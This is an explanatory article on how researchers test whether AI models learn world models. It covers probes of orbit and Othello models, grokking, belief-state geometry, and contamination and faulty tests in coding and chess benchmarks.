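In the walker example, R and RRL lead to the same position, so if R appears in the small dataset with the label 1, a model that extrapolates from position should also predict 1 for RRL. If position 4 doesn't appear in the dataset, either label is acceptable for it, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy. Write m_D(x) for the prediction on input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) for the state of x. The two scores are probabilities over random datasets and random pairs of inputs:

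R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures a model's inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB measures its bias towards distinguishing state. A model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB. Each state's label is set by a coin toss, so two different states get different labels only half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that guesses at random also gives different answers half the time, so it does well on D-IB and badly on R-IB.

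Exact matches are no use for orbits, because two orbits almost never share a state. For these, the researchers measure how close the predictions for two inputs are, on average, across the datasets:

I(x, x′) = −E_D[ (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² ]

The test compares this with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state and learns from equally small datasets. If the model extrapolates from the state, its values should match the oracle's.

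### Five formulas for gravity

The orbit model with an R² above 0.9999 on held-out orbits had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of persistence. For the probe, the researchers fine-tuned the model on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

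The model's five wrong force laws came from a separate test. The researchers fine-tuned it to output the strength of gravity in about 9,000 systems with one planet each, and added two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. The masses stay the same within a system, so the model only had to work out the effect of distance. A program then searched for a short formula that fitted the model's answers, a method called symbolic regression. Three of the five formulas it found, one for each sample of solar systems, don't contain the distance at all, including

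F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

The oracle's answers led to Newton's law all five times. The oracle used no physics. It predicted each force from the two labelled cases with the most similar states, so it was in effect a memoriser with access to the true state. A model can therefore pass this test without containing the law of gravity, which makes the transformer's failure more serious. But the transformer's five formulas don't mean that it contained five laws. They all came from the same fine-tuned model, and a formula search can easily return a different formula for each sample when the answers follow no simple formula.

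In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' force predictions for the other moments were poor. The models were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are long out of date. They could certainly have written down Newton's law if asked, so at least part of the difficulty was recognising that it applied.

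### Othello and the untrained network

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on five kinds of network trained on Othello games, all of which nearly always predicted legal moves. As a control, they fine-tuned untrained networks of the same designs on the same small datasets. They also tested all the networks on ordinary new tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs on the board.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | Disc task, untrained | Disc task, trained |
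|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

The trained transformer scored 0.703 for respecting state (R-IB), slightly below the 0.708 scored by an untrained transformer. The untrained transformer was also better at distinguishing boards. The trained transformer's R-IB is therefore no evidence that it learned anything about the board from the games.

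The untrained transformer may have scored so well partly because sequences with the same moves in a different order often lead to the same board. A network that responds only to which squares have been filled can therefore appear to recognise boards. The researchers selected openings that make this shortcut less useful, but they also tested the shorter sequences within those openings, where it may still work.

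The scores also depend on the size of the small datasets. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853. A score is hard to interpret without an untrained network's score at the same dataset size.

On the disc task, training on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent, so it had learned something reusable from the games that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues report that the probe does predict success on new tasks. They combine its two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and find correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 with accuracy on three tasks, but they give only the size of each correlation, not its sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives practically the same sizes with a minus sign. Networks with a higher ratio therefore tended to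 do worse on the new tasks, which suggests that the ratio is a poor guide to how well a network will transfer. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, about 23, because it answers almost arbitrarily and so rarely treats different boards alike.

The probe is more informative about which boards a network confuses. Training on next moves does little to make a network distinguish two boards that allow the same moves, so the researchers calculated D-IB separately for such pairs. The trained transformer scored 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves. All five networks scored lower on the same-moves pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for each. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Boards with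 the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, which could account for some of the difference in scores.

### Newton from a two-step context

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

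Liu and colleagues looked for a linear formula that recovers a bin's position from the list of numbers the released model had learned for it. The best formula had an R² of about 0.86. Over the model's range of 100 astronomical units, that is a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. They conclude that a model that represents position this poorly can't compute a force that depends on distance. However, the model's predictions were far more accurate than the positions this formula recovered, so it must have had finer information about position in some other form.

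Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found they worked worse than tokens. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, small errors built up over a rollout until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to such errors. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than tokens at every training set size tested.

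The resulting model was Keplerian. When it received 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When the researchers cut the context to two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and about 0.999 for the force.

Two positions are enough because they show both where the planet is and how fast it is moving, just as two photographs do for a pendulum. Over a short time step Δt,

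next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration comes from gravity, so a network given only two positions has to compute the effect of the force. The probe result is less surprising given the same equation, because subtraction recovers the acceleration from an accurate prediction and the two inputs. A linear probe might therefore find the force in any network that predicts well from two positions. The contrast with the longer context is better evidence that the two networks work differently.

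Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can represent gravitational force without a built-in law of gravity, so the earlier failure was not a limit of transformers in general. But they used a simpler problem, with one planet, one time step and the same strength of gravity in every system. Limiting the context to two positions also builds in the assumption that older positions are irrelevant, which is part of what Newton's theory implies about the problem. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about a Keplerian learning system, attributing its success partly to built-in assumptions that encode some of Kepler's insight.

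The Newtonian model also made less accurate forecasts than the Keplerian one. Longer contexts gave more accurate rollouts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a fitted ellipse being more robust to noise. A developer who chose between the two models by forecast error would therefore pick the Keplerian one.

### Missing knowledge or a poor way of drawing it out

Fine-tuning changes the model that the tester wants to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the network. The most cautious was to leave the network unchanged ("frozen") and train only a linear readout of its internal activity. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

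| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear readout of the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The network evidently contained much of the information about force before fine-tuning and lost it during fine-tuning. An error of 25 per cent is still far from Newton's law, and the formula recovered from the readout contained a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depends on distance and mass.

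Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation is incomplete, because distance matters just as much to the force when the star's mass is fixed. It also doesn't fit the experiment that produced the five wrong formulas, in which Vafa and colleagues used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

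Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernova explosions badly. A linear readout of the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140 per cent, but fine-tuning a whole network reduced the error to 18 per cent. The network had apparently learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

The task used for fine-tuning can affect whether a model applies new knowledge to other tasks, even when the model has a usable map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The model never received coordinates, but its internal activity came to resemble a map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the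 model on them using one kind of question at a time. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities to a significant extent in all the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. A tester who had fine-tuned only on distances might have concluded that the model had no shared map.

If a model fails a new task after fine-tuning, this shows that one way of adapting it did not work. That is enough for someone who plans to adapt it that way, but it does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. The evidence that it does is stronger if the model fails with varied data and several methods, including a readout of the frozen network. Success is evidence of prior knowledge only if an untrained network does much worse with the same examples.

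### Exploring first and answering later

Some tests avoid fine-tuning by letting an agent explore an unfamiliar system and then giving it a new task there. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called WorldTest. In the first phase, the agent acts freely, without a goal or a score, and can reset the system at any time. In the second phase, it faces a task in the same system or an altered version. It knows the type of task in advance but not the details. WorldTest scores only the agent's behaviour, so it works for both people and programs.

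AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of simple games. Each world has three tasks:

- Prediction: the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- Change detection: one of the world's rules changes, and the agent has to report when.
- Planning: the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

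Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9 per cent overall, the highest score Warrier and colleagues report for a language model, compared with 27.5 per cent for the older o3. Claude scored 55.8 per cent on planning, 19.8 per cent on change detection and 44.2 per cent on prediction, where guessing would score about 17 per cent. Stronger models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.6, so its score is a lower bound on what current models can do.

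The human score of 90.2 per cent is based on the 80th percentile of participants' scores, not the average. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile to allow for participants who made little effort. If 5 of the 20 solved a planning problem and the rest failed, the human score for it was 100 per cent. The models had only one attempt at each problem.

A low score can also result from poor exploration, because an agent that never triggers a rule has little chance of learning it. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7 per cent for each of the five models in the main study. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset at all in 31 of the 43 worlds. People saw 92.5 per cent of the rules in operation on average, compared with 69 to 83 per cent for the models.

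Warrier and colleagues built an agent with the exact program for every world in AutumnBench, and it still did much worse than people on all three types of task. An agent that has the dynamics right may therefore still fail because it plans poorly or draws poor inferences from partial observations. Running such an agent alongside the models being tested shows how much of the difficulty remains once the rules are known.

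The research group Epoch AI tested learning from experience in a longer setting, the card game Earthborne Rangers. It gave AI systems the rulebook and let them take notes over up to 30 games, of which only the last fifth counted towards the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with repeated play and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. Because they already had the rules, their flat scores are evidence of a failure to learn better strategies, not a failure to learn the rules.

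## Looking inside the model for the dynamics

The tests so far mostly judge a model by its predictions. A neural network also computes long lists of numbers on the way to each prediction, and a tester with access to them can look there for the system's state and for the rule that updates it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a probe, a small predictor that reads a state variable from the model's internal activity, and score it on held-out cases.
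2. Compare the score with controls. These are the same kind of probe trained on random labels, on an untrained network and on the raw input.
3. Change the internal value and check whether the model's predictions change as the real system's behaviour would.

Suppose a pendulum model receives the last two angles, and a linear probe recovers the angular velocity from its internal activity almost perfectly. This is little evidence that the model computes the velocity, because the velocity is roughly the difference between the two angles divided by the time between them, so a linear probe on the raw input would do just as well. If the model receives pictures instead, a linear probe on the pixels should do much worse, and a good score from the internal activity is evidence that the network computes the velocity.

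### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn to compute a variable instead of just reading it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, a language model. Probes could identify each word's part of speech from ELMo's internal activity. Hewitt and Liang then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained probes to predict it. ELMo could not have encoded these tags, so a probe could only memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

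| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe could memorise almost any tagging, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word representations, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

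*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these random tags ignore context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best program for the control only memorises. A tester can answer part of this objection by designing the control around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with internal states from different points in a language model's reasoning. Transplanting earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could predict success just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. In the layers the study focused on, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

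### Floors, ceilings and unused information

The raw-input control can also be put on a scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, defines a floor, the best score that a stated set of simple input features allows, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

share of headroom recovered = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes that read the locations of places from the language model Llama 2. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model had an R² of 0.91. Predicting location from the spelling of the names alone gave 0.61, so the probe closed 77 per cent of the gap between spelling and a perfect score of 1. For places in New York City, the probe scored 0.36 and spelling 0.33, a difference within the margin of error, so that probe is not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

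The network may not use information even when it is far above the floor. Suppose the pendulum videos show rods of several colours. The network may carry the colour through all its layers because nothing in training removes it. A probe could then read the colour perfectly, although it has no effect on the predicted swing. Only the third step, changing the internal value, can show whether the network uses it.

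### The board inside an Othello model

Researchers have carried out all three steps on models of Othello, a game in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million random games, each given only as a list of squares. The move it ranked highest was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of new positions. They then trained another model without the games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it could not have relied on memorised games.

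Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the figure of about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the trained network's best layer, but on the untrained network they did hardly better than linear probes.

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its internal activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The average was 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. That result is especially hard to explain by memory, because no recorded game contains such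 a board.

The linear probes had failed because they looked for each disc's colour, while the model represents whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Working out colour from ownership requires multiplication, which a linear probe cannot do. If ownership is +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and the turn is +1 for black and −1 for white, a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", which raised the best accuracy of a linear probe from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent. They could also change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a fixed vector to the activity at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position.

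Garg later added a raw-input control, a program that records who placed each disc but never changes a disc's colour. It gets about 80 per cent of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74 per cent in Garg's tests, so disc placement alone could explain its accuracy. The linear "mine or yours" probe scored 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the control and a perfect score, so the network had also computed which discs change colour.

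### Many local rules

This network has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps. Nanda and colleagues point out that it cannot update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

In 2024, another group of researchers argued that the network does this with many local rules. One neuron, for example, responds when someone has just played on square A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule covers only those squares and is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct its errors. The researchers' best guess was that the network had no general procedure for updating the board, though they could not rule one out.

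Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically by fitting a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict each neuron's activity. These questions explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the network's eight layers. When the researchers replaced neurons of this kind with the fitted rules, the model still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing the neurons seriously damaged its predictions.

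They then switched off only the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs, such as a diagonal that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 8 per cent of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe, but in most cases something else in the network kept the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that some circuits carry changes of ownership across many moves. These circuits do not fit the description of local rules.

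The local rules and the board representation are compatible, since the network can use the rules to compute the board. The network also seems able to find legal moves without the full board. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler check may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network was still using it.

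### One board, several sets of rules

Finding a representation of the board inside a model does not show which rules the model applies to it. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. In that version, probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the model's board representation almost as well as probes trained on the altered game, so the network was using much the same representation for two different dynamics.

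Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the network's middle layers that identifies which game is being played. Some openings are legal in two of the games but lead to different boards, and changing the mechanism's activity switched the rules the network applied to these openings. This result is more direct evidence about dynamics than a probe for the board can give.

They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy with the names of the squares scrambled. The probes for the two games seemed unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03, where 1 would mean a match. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, while the best rotation of random probes gave only 0.68. The network had learned the same structure for both games, which a direct comparison of the probes would have missed.

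*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) looked for the game's rules inside a model of ordinary Othello. Linear probes could tell legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square. A measure based on how far the model's internal activity moves between turns also ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the board determines which moves are legal, so a probe can detect legality without revealing how the network updates the board. The researchers have not yet tested whether editing these representations changes the model's moves.

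### Grokking and modular addition

Researchers have worked out a whole mechanism in a simpler case, addition in clock arithmetic. With 97 hours on the clock, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which a network trains on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets all the training pairs right but does badly on the rest. Much later, with no new data, it learns to solve the others too. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking. The delay disappears when the training data include a larger share of the pairs.

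In 2023, Neel Nanda and a different group of colleagues worked out how such a network adds. It represents each number as an angle and adds by rotation. For a clock with p hours and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by

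cos(w(a + b − c))

This peaks at 1 when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, the closest wrong answer on a 97-hour clock would score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network therefore adds the scores for several values of k, which peak together only at the right answer.

Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could separate it from memorisation. They removed the components with the important values of k from the network's output and measured the error on the training pairs. Early in training, this raised the error only slightly, because the network was relying on memorised answers, but later it raised the error sharply. When they instead kept only those components, the error on the test pairs began to fall well before the full network's test performance improved. The general method had therefore been forming gradually while the test score was still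 poor. The test score then improved suddenly as training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same method in an image generator, which also groks modular addition and combines periodic features using the same identities.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on multiplication uses another simple method based on rotations. On a clock with 113 hours, every number except zero is a power of 3, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 17 on the clock. The researchers found the method by analysing the network in terms of these exponents. Analysing multiplication as if it were addition had made the mechanism seem much messier,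 with every frequency involved.

Language models learn arithmetic from much more varied data, and their methods look less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that several language models add numbers using a collection of heuristics. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. The right answer scores highest because it fits the most patterns. In 2025, however, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that similar models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like the rotations above. The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. For example, a neuron that responds to every answer ending in 7 could be one part of a rotation that repeats every ten numbers. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows how current models do arithmetic.

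### Belief states in random processes

In the earlier two-coin example, the causal state corresponds to a degree of belief. Let b be the probability that the chosen coin is the biased one, which lands heads 75 per cent of the time. After a toss lands heads, Bayes' rule gives

new b = 0.75b ÷ (0.75b + 0.5(1 − b))

The belief b starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 after heads, and then falls to about 0.43 after tails. A model that tracks this belief should have an internal quantity that follows the same path.

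With three hidden possibilities, the belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one possibility. For some processes, the points for different histories form a fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues looked for such patterns in transformers in 2024. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they found this geometry in the internal activity of transformers trained on sequences from processes with hidden states.

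*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two random processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about both with an R² of at least 0.992. But the choice of layer matters. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found the expected pattern in the final layer but a different fractal at an intermediate stage.

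This evidence is weaker when the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief. In the coin example, the probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.25b, so the model's prediction is enough to calculate b. Finding b inside the model then adds little to knowing that it predicts well. A stricter test uses a process in which two beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later symbols.

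The pattern is also harder to find in ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text that depended on a hidden variable with eight states. At the best layer, a linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current state 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer. A control model that did not represent these beliefs could still identify the state better than chance, so identifying the state is the weaker test. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* searched a language model for similar patterns and found only one candidate supported by both prediction and intervention.

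### Explaining failures from the inside

Examining a model's internals can reveal the cause of a failure when its behaviour alone does not. For example, the taxi model's illegal moves could come from a wrong map or from errors in tracking its position on a correct one. To test the map directly, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the representation of one intersection into the model, gave it a move and recorded which intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. This tests the rule that takes one state to the next, which a probe for the current position cannot do.

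They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. Its ability to follow the streets was therefore partly separate from its ability to choose a route.

The illegal moves came mostly from interference. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping representations, and on long rides far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens. Other intersections can then influence the next move. Removing this interference cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. Knowing the cause, a tester can predict that long rides to distant destinations are the most likely to produce illegal moves, and a developer can try to strengthen the position signal instead of adding more street data.

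### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful edit. The black-and-white probes failed on a model that represented the board almost perfectly in another form, and the mechanism for multiplication looked disorderly until researchers used the right coordinates. The same caution applies to the orbit model's poor spatial map and the pendulum model's wrong responses to internal edits. Francisco and colleagues acknowledge that the pendulum's dynamics could have been outside the part of the model's activity that they changed.

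A probe's score can also fall because the data have become less informative. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several imperfect studies, then made the errors within each study more important. The probe's R² for a quantity that the model needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest R² the data allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The model recovered about the same share of the headroom as before (78 per cent, then 82 per cent), so the lower score was not evidence that its representation had got worse.

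Before concluding that a model lacks a variable, a tester should try other layers, other encodings and nonlinear probes, and check that the input contains enough information to determine the variable. A probe that works needs its own controls and fresh test cases, because trying many probes can produce a good score by chance. Even then, as Vafa and colleagues point out, several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activity, and probing cannot show which one the model uses.

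## Judging claims about what large models can do

By July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about covering the links of a network with loops. OpenAI mentions this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an article about the model's low scores on unfamiliar computer games. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent on these games, all of which people can solve. Concluding that the model "reasons" or "memorises" would fit only one of the two results. It is better to start from the exact claim and choose a test that could show it to be false.

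### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Suitable test | Weaker evidence that people often offer |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do more tasks of this kind | New items of the same kind, written after its training | A high score on a public benchmark |
| It can cope with new kinds of situation | Cases from a withheld regime, or far from anything likely to be in the training data | New items of a familiar kind |
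| It can simulate a system | Predictions of the effects of interventions, checked against the system | Accurate forecasts of the undisturbed system |
| It can make discoveries | Problems with no known answer, with a record of every attempt | One announced success |
| It cannot help anyone do serious harm | Determined attempts to get such help, using the model's best set-up | Signs that it only memorised its answers |

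Testing a claim that a model can do someone's job requires a sample of that person's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

### Software repairs with public answers

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the usual evidence that a model could repair real software. It has 500 problems from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes a set of tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark.

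One problem is that models may have seen the original repairs in training, since the repairs are public. OpenAI checked three models from three different companies, and each could reproduce a repair or the exact wording of a problem for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

The other reason is faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description didn't mention, so working repairs failed.

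Faulty test items and memorisation make each other worse. About 82 items, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model working only from the task descriptions could hardly score above 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Further gains would mostly come from knowing details that the descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had added a setting called "edit_only", which the hidden tests required.

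OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete repairs. By the more cautious of OpenAI's two counts, a model that passed all of these and every sound task would score only about 77 per cent. The best model must therefore also have passed some tasks with misleading instructions, missing requirements or overly strict tests, and it may have guessed or remembered what those tests required.

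### Chess puzzles and unfamiliar positions

A model's score on new test items can support a claim about how it will do on similar items, but people often use it to support a broader claim. The developers of ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters, presented its score on checkmate puzzles as evidence that it could understand and apply the rules of chess. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested this interpretation by training KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on positions and their best moves.

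The version of KinGPT trained on 13.3 million puzzles found the right move in 81.7 per cent of the positions in new checkmate puzzles, compared with 27.9 per cent for the better of two ChessGPT models. Tang had removed exact copies of the test positions from the training data, but the training and test puzzles came from the same database. Another version, trained on positions from games between chess engines, scored 2.2 per cent and made a legal move only 28.3 per cent of the time. It had about 240 times fewer training positions, so the kind of position may not be the only reason for its lower score.

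Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a model can score well on puzzles without a general grasp of chess. It cannot show how ChessGPT finds its moves. KinGPT also generalised to puzzles it had never seen.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, vary the distance from familiar cases directly. Without access to the models' training data, they estimate familiarity from how a position arises. They made three sets of 500 positions:

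- Known openings, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Positions after ten random legal moves by each side, leaving out any in the database.
- Random placements of the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side, which would hardly ever arise in a real game.

The models had to name the best move. The table shows the share of answers in which two models, at their lowest reasoning settings, gave no legal move.

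| Model | Known openings | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Illegal moves are better evidence than bad ones, because a good move may be harder to find in a strange position, while the rules are the same everywhere. But scattered pieces may create more checks and pins than an opening does, which may make the rules harder to apply. In one of the paper's examples, the player to move is in check, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 missed it. The models also received each position as a line of text, and Pleiss and colleagues did not test other ways of presenting the board. Claude's figure is partly due to a limit on answer length, which it reached in 200 of the 500 random placements, usually before giving a move. Without the cut-off answers, its rate was 54.3 per cent.

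The study measures the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions as a ratio:

gap = average loss on random placements ÷ average loss on known openings

The loss of a chess move is how much it worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, with a maximum of 1,000 for an illegal move. When GPT-5 reasoned for longer, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 on openings and from about 846 to 299 on random placements. The ratio between the two losses rose from 16 to 25 because the loss on openings fell by a larger proportion. Longer reasoning removed most of the loss on random placements, but a tester who reported only the ratio would conclude that it had made generalisation worse.

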